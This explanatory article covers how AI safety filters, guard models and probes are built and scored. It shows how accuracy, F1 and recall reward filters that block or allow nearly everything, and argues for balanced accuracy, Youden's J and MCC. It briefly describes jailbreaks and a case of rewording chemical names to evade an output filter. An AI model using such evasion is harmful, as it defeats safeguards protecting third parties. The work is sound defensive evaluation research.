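# Detecting safety filters that block or allow almost everything before they are deployed

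## What a safety filter does and what makes one one-sided

A safety filter is a component of an AI system that labels a request, an answer or a planned action as harmful or benign, and then blocks it or lets it pass. Developers put filters around large language models because some users can still get harmful answers from a model trained to refuse harmful requests. The usual term in the literature is "guardrail", which covers everything from a list of banned phrases to a second language model that checks the first.

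A safety filter is one-sided if it blocks nearly all items, harmful and benign alike, or passes nearly all of them. It can still have decent accuracy if its usual verdict is correct for most of the test set. Counting blocks in live traffic doesn't reveal a filter that passes nearly everything, because most live traffic is benign and a good filter passes nearly all of it too. For example, the system described in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), built at Anthropic, flagged only 0.05% of production traffic, yet no attacker got full answers to all eight forbidden test questions in 1,700 hours of trying. Detecting a one-sided filter therefore requires checking its verdicts on harmful and benign items separately.

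### Where filters sit and what they are made of

A filter can act before a request reaches the model, while the model computes its answer, or after it has written one. Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025) use this division in *SoK*, their survey of defences against jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get past a model's safeguards. An output filter can also act before the answer is finished. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained one that scores the answer after every token (a word or part of a word) and cuts it off once a score exceeds a set limit. A filter that checks only the answer can miss harmful content. Attackers told the model to write "food flavorings" instead of naming a chemical reagent, which made the answer look harmless. Cunningham and colleagues responded with a filter that scores the answer together with the request.

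When a language model can run commands and send data, the filter can also check its actions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a filter that checks risky commands from the company's programming agent before they run. The filter receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's own prose, so that a persuasive justification cannot sway the verdict.

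The simplest filter is a word list, which blocks any text containing a listed phrase. Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) point out in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* that a program can enforce such a rule without error. But harm usually lies in a text's meaning or effects, which a list of phrases doesn't capture. A more capable filter is a small classifier, a language model such as BERT that a developer trains on labelled examples to output a probability of harm. A guard model, such as Meta's Llama Guard, is a full language model that a developer has trained or prompted to judge content.

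A probe is a small classifier whose input is another model's activations, the internal numbers that model computes as it processes text. The monitored model produces those numbers anyway, so a probe adds very little computation. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) puts it at less than a ten-thousandth of what a language model would need for the same job. Google has deployed such probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Developers often use several kinds of filter together. LlamaFirewall, one of the tools covered in *guardscope* (2026), combines a jailbreak detector, a check of the agent's actions against its stated goal, and a scanner for insecure code.

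### From a score to a verdict

Most filters compute a harm score s(x) for each item x, block the item if s(x) is at or above a threshold τ, and pass it otherwise. *No Free Lunch With Guardrails* (Kumar, Birur and colleagues, 2025) gives essentially this rule for commercial moderation services and for BERT classifiers. For a probe, Kramár and colleagues compute the score as σ(f(X) + b), where X stands for the activations, f is the probe, b is a constant and σ maps the result to the range from 0 to 1. If a guard model answers "accept" or "reject", a developer with access to the probability it assigns to "reject" can use that probability as the score.

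Choosing the threshold τ requires a judgement about how bad each kind of error is. Kramár and colleagues picked the threshold that minimised a weighted sum of errors on validation data. They gave a weight of 50 to blocking ordinary traffic, 5 to missing an attack, and 2 to blocking a legitimate security question that resembles an attack. Cunningham and colleagues set the main filter in one of their systems to flag 0.1% of WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. They placed a first filter before it that needs less computing and has a much lower threshold, so it sends about 10% of traffic to the main filter. This rate is tolerable because a wrong flag from the first filter uses some extra computing time but doesn't refuse the user.

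### Four outcomes and two rates

A binary verdict on an item that is either harmful or benign has four possible outcomes. Take a filter that catches 80% of harmful items and wrongly blocks 5% of benign ones, and call it the working filter. On 1,000 items of each kind it gives these counts:

| | Blocked | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 harmful items | 800 true positives | 200 false negatives (misses) |
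| 1,000 benign items | 50 false positives (false alarms) | 950 true negatives |

The catch rate is the share of harmful items that the filter blocks, here 800/1,000. It is also called the true-positive rate, recall, sensitivity or hit rate. The false-block rate is the share of benign items that the filter blocks, here 50/1,000. It is usually called the false-positive rate or false-alarm rate. Many papers report the miss rate (false-negative rate) instead of the catch rate; it is 100% minus the catch rate. Wang and colleagues' "pass guardrail rate" is a miss rate measured on jailbreak attempts.

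Their "attack success rate" is a different quantity, because it counts an attack only if the filter passes it and the model then produces the harmful answer. A filter that blocks nothing, combined with a model that refuses well by itself, will therefore show a low attack success rate. Coding conventions also differ between papers. Kumar and colleagues write 1 for an accepted item, while Kramár and colleagues write 1 for a flagged one.

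A filter's operating point is its catch rate and false-block rate at a chosen threshold. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) uses the term the same way for probes whose threshold stays fixed while the developer updates the underlying model. Anthropic's filter for agent actions has one operating point with its fast first stage alone and another when a slower second stage re-examines whatever the first flags. The first stage alone misses 6.6% of dangerous actions and blocks 8.5% of benign ones. Adding the second stage lowers the false-block rate to 0.4% but raises the miss rate to 17%. Both miss rates are based on only 52 real dangerous actions.

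### The extremes and the line between them

The always-block filter has a catch rate and a false-block rate of 100%, while both rates are 0% for the always-allow filter. Amer and colleagues observe that each perfectly meets one of the two demands on a filter, since the first stops everything forbidden and the second lets through everything permitted.

Real filters come close to both extremes. Kramár and colleagues tested probes trained only on short prompts. One probe averages its score over all the tokens of a prompt. On short prompts, it caught 86% of attacks and blocked about 1% of benign prompts. On prompts of up to a million tokens, it caught only 0.9% of attacks and blocked 0.5% of benign prompts. Another probe adds up the highest score from each of its components anywhere in the prompt. It did about as well on short prompts (90% and 1%), but on long ones it caught every attack and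 blocked 82% of benign prompts.

People can be one-sided filters too. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a study in which an agent asked each of 1,053 paid testers to approve a series of commands, one plainly dangerous and the rest routine. The testers stopped the dangerous command 13.6% of the time, but only about 5% of the time after 50 or more earlier prompts. Claude Code's ordinary users reject 3% of approval prompts. The two groups are different, but if most of the commands that ordinary users reject are harmless, a reviewer who has already seen 50 prompts is barely more likely to stop a dangerous command than a safe one.

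In general, if a filter's catch rate equals its false-block rate, its verdict carries no information about harm, whatever the shared rate is. By Bayes' rule, a block multiplies the odds that an item is harmful by the catch rate divided by the false-block rate. For the working filter, a block multiplies the odds by 80/5 = 16, and a pass multiplies them by 20/95, or about 0.21. When the two rates are equal, both multipliers are 1, so the verdict doesn't change the odds. The rates are equal for a filter that blocks 30% of requests at random, and for one that blocks long messages when length has nothing to do with harm. These filters are no more useful than the always-allow filter, even though their verdicts vary from item to item.

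A one-sided filter's decisions can still carry some information. When the probe that blocked 82% of long benign prompts flags a prompt, the odds that the prompt is harmful rise only 1.2-fold. But the probe passed no attacks, so its rare passes are evidence that a prompt is benign. This suggests that its scores contain information that its threshold discards.

### Two faults that look alike

A filter can block or allow almost everything for either of two reasons. It may have a *separation fault*, meaning that it gives harmful and benign items much the same scores, so no threshold can divide them. Or it may have a *threshold fault*, meaning that it scores harmful items higher but its threshold lies above or below nearly all the scores. Moving the threshold fixes a threshold fault, but with a separation fault it only trades one kind of error for the other.

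Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out faint signals, gives each property its own number. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, apply it to refusals by language models. With H for the catch rate and F for the false-block rate,

d′ = z(H) − z(F)  and  c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)],

where z(p) is the point on a standard bell curve below which a share p of the curve lies. The number d′ measures how far apart the two groups of scores are, and it is zero exactly when H = F. The criterion c tells where the threshold sits, and a lower value means more blocking. The working filter has d′ = 2.49 and c = 0.40.

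Now keep d′ fixed and move only the threshold. If the scores of both groups follow bell curves of equal width, as the formulas assume, the working filter passes through these operating points:

| Threshold | Catch rate | False-block rate |
|---|---|---|
| Far too high | 4% | 0.001% |
| High | 27% | 0.1% |
| As set | 80% | 5% |
| Low | 95% | 20% |
| Far too low | 99.999% | 96% |

The filter in the top row allows almost everything and the filter in the bottom row blocks almost everything, but the scores are the same in every row.

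*MIRROR* (2026) reports a clear case of the threshold fault in a radiology model that looks for 14 findings in medical images. Eleven of the 14 labels never fired in 12,000 test studies at the default threshold of 0.5, yet the scores for all 14 ranked the images better than chance. One label that never fired had an AUROC of 0.83, which means that a random image with the finding outscored a random image without it 83% of the time. The findings were rare, so training had pushed almost every score below 0.5. A separate threshold for each label would address this without a bigger model.

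*What the Guard Misses, the Robot Executes* (2026) shows both faults in guard models that screen instructions to robots for implied harm. The researchers reset each guard's threshold so that it flagged one of 71 benign instructions. This closed most of the gap on the set where the scores already separated harmful from benign instructions well (AUROC 0.98 to 1.00). On another set, with AUROC between 0.74 and 0.96, the guards could catch the harm only by blocking substantially more benign instructions. A threshold based on the one or two highest-scoring items out of 71 is unreliable, but the contrast between the two sets fits the theory.

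Rewording a guard model's instructions may do little more than move its threshold. Gupta and Tanwisuth gave 13 chat models system prompts that stressed either refusing or answering. Every model refused more readily under the refusal prompts, with an average c of 0.30, compared with 0.55 under the answering prompts. Changes in d′ were smaller and less consistent. Because the study measured chat models' own refusals, applying the result to guard models is an inference, though a natural one. Three of the 13 models also received at most 30 requests each.

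Some filters give so few intermediate scores that moving the threshold changes little. In *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026), a guard model that reasons before it answers put 99.8% of its scores at zero or one. When held to a false-block rate of 1%, it kept only about a tenth of its recall. A high AUROC doesn't guarantee good recall at a low false-block rate. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) found jailbreak detectors that had an AUROC of at least 0.85 on some families of attack but caught under 20% of those attacks at a nominal 5% false-block rate. Their scores separated attacks from benign prompts well on average, but too many attacks scored below the highest-scoring benign prompts, so separation was still poor at the only thresholds an operator could accept.

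### Failing open and failing closed

A filter fails open if a fault makes it let through what it should block, and it fails closed if a fault makes it block what it should let through. MITRE's *CWE-636*, an entry in a standard catalogue of software weaknesses, defines failing open as falling back to a less secure state after an error. For safety filters, the two terms also cover errors caused by a bad default setting or a threshold that someone has moved too far. Code can easily end up failing open. *When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (2026) reports that an optional policy check in Google's Gemini CLI, a programming agent, allows the action on five of its six return paths, including those for an empty reply, an unreadable reply and a failed request.

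*PolicyGuard* (2026), by contrast, describes a filter that keeps confidential data out of prompts to coding agents and blocks on any timeout, network error or unrecognised answer. The stated reason is that a miss exposes data irreversibly, while a false alarm only inconveniences the developer.

That reasoning holds when a block does little harm. When a filter fails open, the harmful output or action often hurts someone who never used the system, and the operator may hear of it late or never. When it fails closed, it blocks users with legitimate requests, who tend to complain at once. How much a block harms them depends on what happens next. In Claude Code, a wrong block usually leads to one retry, and after three blocks in a row the agent turns to a human. Someone asking which household chemicals are dangerous to mix may have no other way to get the answer, and Amer and colleagues warn that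 blocking permitted material can withhold the information a person needs to recognise a danger.

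## How a one-sided filter earns a good overall score

Developers usually summarize a filter's test results with one number, most often accuracy or F1. Either number depends on both the filter and the mix of harmful and benign items in the test set. For a filter that blocks everything or allows everything, the score depends only on the mix, so developers can calculate it from the class counts without running the filter.

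### What the constant filters score

Let p be the test set's base rate, the share of its items that are harmful. Accuracy is the share of items the filter classifies correctly. The always-allow filter is right about every benign item and wrong about every harmful one, so its accuracy is 1 − p. The always-block filter's accuracy is p.

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of blocked items that are harmful) and the catch rate:

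F1 = 2 × precision × catch rate / (precision + catch rate).

A harmonic mean stays near the smaller of its two inputs, which seems to rule out a good score for a lopsided filter. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* leads with F1 on the grounds that a model has to catch unsafe content without too many false positives. But the always-block filter has a catch rate of 1, and because it blocks the whole test set, its precision is simply p. Its F1 is therefore

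F1 = 2p / (1 + p),

which is 0.67 when half the items are harmful and 0.89 when 80% are. The always-allow filter catches nothing, so its F1 is zero on any test set that contains harmful items.

### Two test sets of 1,000 items

Suppose we test the working filter from the previous section, which catches 80% of harmful items and blocks 5% of benign ones, on 800 harmful and 200 benign items.

| 800 harmful, 200 benign | Harmful blocked | Harmful passed | Benign blocked | Benign passed | Accuracy | F1 |
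|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working filter | 640 | 160 | 10 | 190 | 83.0% | 0.883 |
| Always-block | 800 | 0 | 200 | 0 | 80.0% | 0.889 |
| Always-allow | 0 | 800 | 0 | 200 | 20.0% | 0 |

Now change the mix to 20 harmful and 980 benign items, and leave the filters as they are.

| 20 harmful, 980 benign | Harmful blocked | Harmful passed | Benign blocked | Benign passed | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
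| Working filter | 16 | 4 | 49 | 931 | 94.7% | 0.376 |
| Always-block | 20 | 0 | 980 | 0 | 2.0% | 0.039 |
| Always-allow | 0 | 20 | 0 | 980 | 98.0% | 0 |

When 80% of the items are harmful, the always-block filter has the best F1, even though it blocks all 200 benign items and the working filter blocks only 10. When 2% are harmful, the always-allow filter has the best accuracy because it makes 20 errors, all of them misses, while the working filter makes 53. The working filter's F1 falls from 0.883 to 0.376, although its operating point hasn't changed, because its 49 false blocks now outnumber its 16 catches.

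An always-block filter has a higher F1 than a filter with catch rate H and false-block rate F whenever p, the harmful share of the test set, is above (H − F)/(1 − F), which is 79% for the working filter. An always-allow filter has higher accuracy whenever p is below F/(F + H), which is 5.9% for the working filter. Even a filter that never blocks a benign item has a lower F1 than always-block if p exceeds its catch rate.

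Accuracy can hide misses in real evaluations too. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, had seven language models forecast whether an agent's recorded actions would break a safety rule. A model could have fairly high accuracy and still detect risky cases poorly, since one that judges the many harmless actions correctly can miss a large share of the risky ones and lose little accuracy.

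### Why benign items count for so little in F1

The F1 formula looks different when written in counts. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RePolicy*, use it to score a guard model that first picks the safety policy that applies to an agent's behaviour and then judges the behaviour against it. With harmful as the positive class, their definition is

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN),

where TP counts harmful items blocked, FP benign items blocked and FN harmful items passed. As they point out, the fourth count, benign items correctly passed, does not appear.

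Benign items still affect the score, because each false block makes the denominator larger. But the number of false blocks can't exceed the number of benign items in the test set. In the set with 800 harmful items, the always-block filter has 2TP = 1,600 and 200 false blocks, the maximum possible, so blocking every benign item lowers its F1 by 11 points.

*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports how 21 language models scored on R-Judge, a benchmark in which a model reads the record of an agent's actions and says whether they were unsafe. Of the 571 records, 52.7% are labelled "unsafe", so a model that always answers "unsafe" gets an F1 of 0.690. That would rank it above five of the 21 models, which scored between 0.30 and 0.57 even though all five could tell unsafe records from benign ones to some degree.

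Two other models in that study had almost the same F1 score, although one recognised nearly all the benign records and the other flagged nearly all of them. OpenAI's o3-mini recognised 97% of the benign records as benign and had an F1 of 0.702. Llama-3.1-8B recognised 4% of them, and its published rates imply that it also flagged practically every unsafe record, which puts its F1 at about 0.70.

Choosing a threshold by F1 can also produce an always-block filter. Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014), in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, prove that if a classifier's scores carry no information, labelling every item positive maximises its expected F1, whatever the base rate. Suppose a test set contains *a* harmful items, which make up a fraction *p* of the set, and the filter blocks *c* items at random. It expects to catch *cp* harmful items, so its expected F1 is 2*cp*/(*a*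 + *c*), which rises with every additional item it blocks. On a test set that is half harmful, blocking 30% of items at random gives 0.375 and blocking all of them gives 0.667. A developer who uses F1 to tune a filter whose scores don't separate harmful items from harmless ones will therefore end up blocking everything.

### The always-block score on benchmarks in use

The formula requires only a test set's class counts, which several recent papers publish for the sets that developers use for guard models. The counts below for ToxicChat and AegisSafetyTest come from *Taiwan Safety Benchmark and Breeze Guard* (2026), and those for WildGuardTest and BeaverTails come from *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026). The XSTest counts come from Artificial Analysis, and the HINTBench counts from Jiang and colleagues. The last column gives the F1 that the working filter would get if its two rates held on every set.

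| Benchmark | Contents | Harmful share | Always-block F1 | Working filter F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | Real prompts to a public chatbot | 12.7% | 0.23 | 0.75 |
| WildGuardTest | Chatbot responses | 16.7% | 0.29 | 0.78 |
| XSTest | Harmless prompts with alarming words, and unsafe prompts | 44.4% | 0.62 | 0.86 |
| BeaverTails | Questions with answers | 57.4% | 0.73 | 0.87 |
| AegisSafetyTest | Prompts | 64.9% | 0.79 | 0.88 |
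| HINTBench | Records of agents' actions | 82.2% | 0.90 | 0.88 |

An F1 of 0.79 is thus a strong result on ToxicChat, but on AegisSafetyTest it is not evidence that a filter works. The share of toxic prompts can also vary within one benchmark. In ToxicChat, it is 12.7% among the human-annotated test items but roughly 7% among the 5,083 prompts that Artificial Analysis ran, where the always-block filter would get an F1 of only 0.13.

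A developer can also exploit these differences, knowingly or not, by setting a separate threshold for each benchmark. *HaloGuard 2.0*, a guard model for chatbot answers, applies one decision rule to every benchmark because there is no way to know in deployment which distribution a request comes from. Setting separate thresholds inflated its average F1 by about three points.

### All-harmful test sets and averages

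Some test sets contain no benign items. Every block is then correct, so any filter that blocks anything has a precision of 1, and F1 reduces to 2H/(1 + H), where H is the catch rate. Blocking more items never lowers this score, and a filter that blocks everything gets an F1 of 1. On a test set with only benign items, a filter that allows everything has 100% accuracy, while F1 on the harmful class is zero or undefined for every filter, including a perfect one.

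HiveTrace, which publishes a leaderboard of guard models, reports miss rate and recall for sets with only unsafe items, and false-positive rate and the share of safe items passed for sets with only safe items. This avoids calculating an F1 that can't mean much, but readers still need results from both kinds of set, for the same filter at the same threshold, to know whether the filter is one-sided.

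Averaging over datasets makes a single-class set harder to notice. The main score in RePolicy is the plain average of F1 over six benchmarks of agent behaviour. One of them, AgentHazard, has 2,653 unsafe records and no safe ones, and Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that it cannot assess false alarms. From their counts, the always-block filter would score as follows:

| Benchmark | Unsafe | Safe | Always-block F1 |
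|---|---|---|---|
| ATBench | 500 | 500 | 66.7 |
| R-Judge (a larger version) | 702 | 540 | 72.2 |
| OpenAgentSafety | 189 | 100 | 79.1 |
| ASSEBench | 806 | 670 | 70.6 |
| HINTBench | 583 | 126 | 90.2 |
| AgentHazard | 2,653 | 0 | 100.0 |
| Average | | | 79.8 |

The paper compares RePolicy with 19 other systems. A filter that always blocks would have beaten 16 of them on average score, including all nine specialised guard models. Without AgentHazard, its average drops to 75.8 and it beats ten. RePolicy scores higher, at 88.2. On OpenAgentSafety, however, the always-block filter scores 79.1, higher than every system in the comparison, including RePolicy at 62.8.

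The comparison shows that a guard can average 75 or 80 on this suite whether it tells harmful inputs from safe ones or gives every input the same answer. It doesn't show that the 16 systems are worse than useless, since the working filter also scores lower than always-block on a test set that is 80% harmful.

An average can also hide a filter that is one-sided on only one dataset. A guard that made no errors on five of these benchmarks but blocked every record in HINTBench would average 98.4. If it blocked every record in AgentHazard instead, it would average 100. Lipton and colleagues describe a similar effect for classifiers that assign many labels, where averaging F1 over the labels can hide the fact that the classifier is uninformative about some of them. Pooling all the records before calculating F1 wouldn't help here, because over a third of them come from AgentHazard. The always-block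 filter's pooled F1 is 0.85, higher than its average.

### NeMo Guardrails in the AgentTrust test

*AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026) reports test results for a filter that blocked almost everything: NeMo Guardrails, NVIDIA's toolkit for adding checks to chatbots. The paper compares it and other rivals with Yang's own filter for the commands that AI agents run, also called AgentTrust. One test set has 630 commands, with 188 labelled "allow", 98 "warn" and 344 "block". NeMo Guardrails missed none of the 344 dangerous commands but wrongly flagged 98.4% of the safe ones, and its accuracy was 55.1%.

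NeMo Guardrails' false-block rate of 98.4% means that it flagged 185 of the 188 safe commands and passed three. It also blocked all 344 dangerous commands, so it was right on 347 of 630 commands. That matches the published 55.1% and leaves no correct verdicts among the commands labelled "warn". A filter that blocked everything would have been right 344 times, or 54.6%, so NeMo Guardrails did better by only three commands, about half a percentage point.

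Yang doesn't report F1, but without the 98 "warn" commands it is 2 × 344 / (2 × 344 + 185) = 0.788. Always blocking would score 0.785 on the same 532 commands. Someone shown only "F1 0.79, no missed attacks" would have little reason to suspect that the filter stopped nearly every harmless command an agent tried to run.

Yang ran the same comparison on another set of 300 commands, with a smaller share of dangerous ones. The comparison also included a list of 50 text patterns, which came close to the opposite extreme of allowing everything. It never flagged a safe command, but it missed 88.4% of the dangerous ones in the set of 300 and 85.2% in the set of 630.

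| Accuracy | 300 commands (43% "block") | 630 commands (55% "block") |
|---|---|---|
| NeMo Guardrails | 44.7% | 55.1% |
| Always-block | 43.0% | 54.6% |
| List of 50 patterns | 49.3% | 37.9% |
| Always-allow | 44.3% | 29.8% |

The pattern list scored higher than NeMo Guardrails on one set and much lower on the other, though neither filter behaved very differently on the two sets. NeMo Guardrails even did slightly worse on safe commands in the set where its accuracy was ten points higher.

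This result shows how a one-sided filter scores, but it is weaker evidence about NeMo Guardrails itself. Yang had an interest in the outcome, and adapted the toolkit's input check with a custom prompt that asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 whether an action was safe. The paper denies that the false blocks are a tuning artifact and attributes them to the toolkit's design for chatbot moderation. But when Yang asked DeepSeek-V3 directly, with a different short prompt, it flagged only 3.2% of the safe commands in the set of 630 and missed 1.7% of the dangerous ones. The model could evidently separate the two groups, so the fault was probably in the prompt, the toolkit's check or the code that read the answers, and a different configuration might well have avoided it.

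### The argument for putting recall first

Some evaluators would accept many false blocks for the sake of safety. Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali (2026), in *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models*, rank 14 guard models by recall (the catch rate) because they consider missing harmful content a greater risk than flagging safe content. A filter can have high precision and still miss most of the harmful content. On the paper's test set, for example, OpenAI's GPT-OSS Safeguard had a precision of 81% but missed 75% of the unsafe items.

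Recall is calculated only from harmful items, however, so the always-block filter would come first in this ranking with 100%. Alibaba's Qwen Guard actually came first, with 84%. Its published recall and precision imply that it blocked about 46% of the benign items. The benign labels came from an automatic toxicity score with a cut-off at 0.5, so some of those items may have been borderline, but that seems unlikely to explain the full 46%.

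Qwen Guard also owes its first place to a choice about its threshold. It answers "safe", "controversial" or "unsafe", and Harsh and colleagues counted "controversial" as unsafe. Had they counted it as safe, the model's recall would have been 47% and its rank tenth. Counting it as unsafe also raised the false-block rate from about 7% to 46%. The model's d′, which measures how well a filter separates harmful from benign items, works out at 1.40 when "controversial" counts as safe and 1.09 when it counts as unsafe, so the higher rank did not come from better separation.

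Harsh and colleagues also report F1, but a filter that blocks everything can score well on that too. With 43,393 unsafe and 35,938 safe items, such a filter has an F1 of 0.707, higher than eight of the 14 models. They also tried other cut-offs for the toxicity labels, which changes the share of items that count as unsafe but not the texts or the models' verdicts. With a cut-off of 0.3, 90.6% of the items count as unsafe, and the filter that blocks everything has an F1 of 0.95, higher than all 14 models. With a cut-off of 0.7, 24.4% count as unsafe, and it beats three models.

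Misses may be worse than false blocks in many settings, which is a reason to give misses more weight, but ranking by recall gives false blocks no weight. In the test set with 20 harmful and 980 benign items, replacing the working filter with always-block prevents four misses and adds 931 false blocks. That is an improvement only if a miss is at least 233 times as bad as a false block. Some developers give false blocks more weight than misses, as Kramár and colleagues did for Google's probes. An evaluator who prefers high recall can act on that preference after also specifying how many benign items the filter may block.

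## Metrics that expose a one-sided filter

A filter that gives every item the same verdict can score well on accuracy and F1 because the larger class in a test set outweighs the smaller one. Most alternatives avoid this by measuring harmful and benign items separately before combining the results. In the formulas below, H is the catch rate, F is the false-block rate and p is the share of harmful items. The working filter has H = 80% and F = 5%, and the same two test sets have p = 80% and p = 2%.

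### Balanced accuracy, Youden's J and the lower class accuracy

Balanced accuracy is the average of a filter's accuracy on harmful items and its accuracy on benign items:

balanced accuracy = (H + 1 − F) / 2.

The always-block filter is right about every harmful item and wrong about every benign one, and the always-allow filter does the reverse, so each has a balanced accuracy of 50% on any test set that contains both classes. The working filter has a balanced accuracy of (80% + 95%)/2 = 87.5% on both test sets.

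Youden's J carries the same information on a different scale:

J = H − F = 2 × balanced accuracy − 1.

J is 0 for both constant filters and for any other filter whose two rates are equal. For the working filter it is 0.75. Chicco, Tötsch and Jurman (2021), in *The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is more reliable than balanced accuracy*, explain J using the example of students who look up some answers to a yes/no exam and guess the rest. J equals the share of answers they looked up, regardless of how many of the right answers are "yes". The working filter does as well as one that looks up the right verdict for 75% of items and blocks a random fifth of the rest.

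Balanced accuracy averages a filter's accuracy on harmful and benign items, so it doesn't show which class the errors fall on. A filter that classifies 75% of each class correctly scores 75%, and so does one that catches everything harmful but blocks half of all benign items. In the ranking by Harsh and colleagues, counting Qwen Guard's "controversial" verdicts as unsafe made it block far more of both harmful and benign items, but its balanced accuracy only fell from about 70% to 69%.

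A high balanced accuracy rules out a one-sided filter. Neither class accuracy can exceed 100%, so neither can be lower than Youden's J, which is their sum minus 100%. A balanced accuracy of 75% therefore guarantees at least 50% on each class, and 95% guarantees at least 90%. A balanced accuracy of 60% doesn't rule out a one-sided filter, since the filter might block every harmful item and allow only 20% of benign ones.

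This guarantee covers only the items that go into the score. *The bitter lesson of misuse detection* presents BELLS, a benchmark from the AI safety centre CeSIA, whose score is a kind of balanced accuracy. Half the weight goes to allowing plain benign prompts, a quarter to catching harmful prompts inside a jailbreak, and a quarter to catching harmful prompts asked directly. Some commercial filters in the test blocked every question inside a known jailbreak template, even a request for a hot chocolate recipe, but often passed harmful questions asked directly. A filter that blocked everything in a jailbreak template and allowed everything else would score 75%. Benign prompts in jailbreak templates would expose this behaviour, but CeSIA left them out of the score because a jailbreak makes even a harmless request ambiguous.

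A simple alternative to averaging is to report the lower of the two class accuracies, min(H, 1 − F). Both constant filters get 0, the half-blocking filter gets 50%, and the working filter gets 80% on both test sets. But a filter that blocks half of all items at random also gets 50%, the same as the half-blocking filter, while J is 0 for the random filter and 0.5 for the half-blocking one. The metric also depends only on the lower accuracy, so the working filter's false-block rate could quadruple to 20% without changing its score.

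None of these three metrics depends on the base rate, so results from different test sets are easier to compare, but the metrics don't show how often a block is wrong. On the set with 2% harmful items, 49 of the working filter's 65 blocks were of benign items, and its J is still 0.75.

### The Matthews correlation coefficient

The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is the ordinary correlation between an item's true label and the filter's verdict, with harmful and blocked coded as 1, benign and passed as 0. It ranges from −1 to 1. In counts,

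MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)].

On the set with 80% harmful items, the working filter's MCC is (640 × 190 − 10 × 160) / √(650 × 800 × 200 × 350) = 0.63. On the set with 2% harmful items, it is 0.43. A formula from Chicco and colleagues explains the difference. If b is the share of all items that the filter blocks,

MCC = J × √[p(1 − p) / (b(1 − b))].

The working filter's Youden's J, the share of harmful items it blocks minus the share of benign items it blocks, is 0.75 on both the 2% harmful and the 80% harmful test sets. The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) equals J times √(p(1 − p) / (q(1 − q))), where p is the share of items that are harmful and q is the share the filter blocks. That square root is 0.57 on the 2% set and 0.84 on the 80% set. The filter's MCC peaks at 0.77 when about 35% of items are harmful, and falls towards 0 as the set approaches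 all harmful or all benign, because MCC also reflects how reliable each verdict is on the test set. Only a quarter of the blocked items in the 2% set are harmful, and 160 of the 350 items that pass in the 80% set are harmful.

For a constant filter, the formula gives 0/0. The always-block filter passes nothing, so TN and FN are both 0, which makes the numerator and the last factor of the denominator 0. A correlation requires both quantities to vary, and a constant verdict doesn't. Chicco and Jurman (2020), in *The advantages of the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) over F1 score*, fill this gap by replacing the zero counts with a tiny number ε. On the set with 800 harmful items, the always-block filter then has

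MCC = (800ε − 200ε) / √[1000 × (800 + ε) × (200 + ε) × 2ε].

As ε shrinks, the numerator falls in proportion to ε but the denominator only in proportion to √ε, so the ratio goes to 0. The limit is the same when the two cells hold unequal tiny numbers, so 0 is a sensible value. If software reports an error instead, and the test set contains both classes, the filter must have given every item the same verdict.

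Chicco and Jurman's convention for MCC works badly when the test set has only one class, because it sets MCC to 1 if the classifier gets every item right. An always-block filter would therefore get a perfect MCC on AgentHazard, which has no safe records. Balanced accuracy and J are undefined there because the false-block rate can't be calculated without safe records. This is an advantage for safety filters, since such a test can't show whether the filter blocks everything, though Chicco and colleagues count it as a disadvantage of the two metrics.

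MCC can also flatter a filter that is nearly constant. NeMo Guardrails, which flagged nearly everything in Yang's AgentTrust test, gets these scores on the commands labelled "allow" or "block":

| Metric | NeMo Guardrails |
|---|---|
| F1 | 0.79 |
| Balanced accuracy | 50.8% |
| Youden's J | 0.016 |
| Lower class accuracy | 1.6% |
| MCC | 0.10 |

All of these metrics except F1 expose the problem, but MCC is six times J because b(1 − b) is tiny when a filter blocks almost everything, which inflates the square root in the MCC formula. An MCC of 0.10 still looks poor, but it points less clearly than J to a filter that blocks everything.

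### AUROC, precision-recall area and catch rate at a fixed false-block rate

The metrics so far use a filter's verdicts at one threshold. If a filter also outputs scores, an evaluator can assess how well these separate harmful from benign items at other thresholds. A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the catch rate against the false-block rate as the threshold moves, and AUROC is the area under it. An equivalent definition is

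AUROC = P(harmful item scores higher than benign item) + ½ P(tie).

A filter that gives every item the same score has an AUROC of 0.5, because every comparison is a tie. The working filter's AUROC depends on its scores, which can't be worked out from its two rates. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, as in the first section's table of thresholds, the AUROC is 0.96 on both test sets.

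That table also shows what AUROC leaves out. The same scores, with the same AUROC of 0.96, gave a catch rate of 4% at the highest threshold and a false-block rate of 96% at the lowest. In *The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) should replace the ROC AUC*, Chicco and Jurman (2023) derive the highest AUROC that is possible for a given operating point:

highest AUROC = H + (1 − F) − H(1 − F).

A working filter can have an area under the ROC curve (AUROC) of 0.99, while a filter that blocks or allows everything has an AUROC of 1. This is possible because AUROC measures how well a filter's scores rank harmful items above benign ones, regardless of the threshold. A filter can rank them perfectly and still be one-sided because its threshold is badly set.

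The paper has a less extreme example from medicine, a model that predicted which patients with chronic kidney disease would survive. Its AUROC was 0.875, but at the usual threshold of 0.5 it recognised most of the survivors and few of the patients who died, and its MCC was only 0.13. An evaluator who saw only the AUROC would have missed this, as with the radiology labels in *MIRROR* that never fired.

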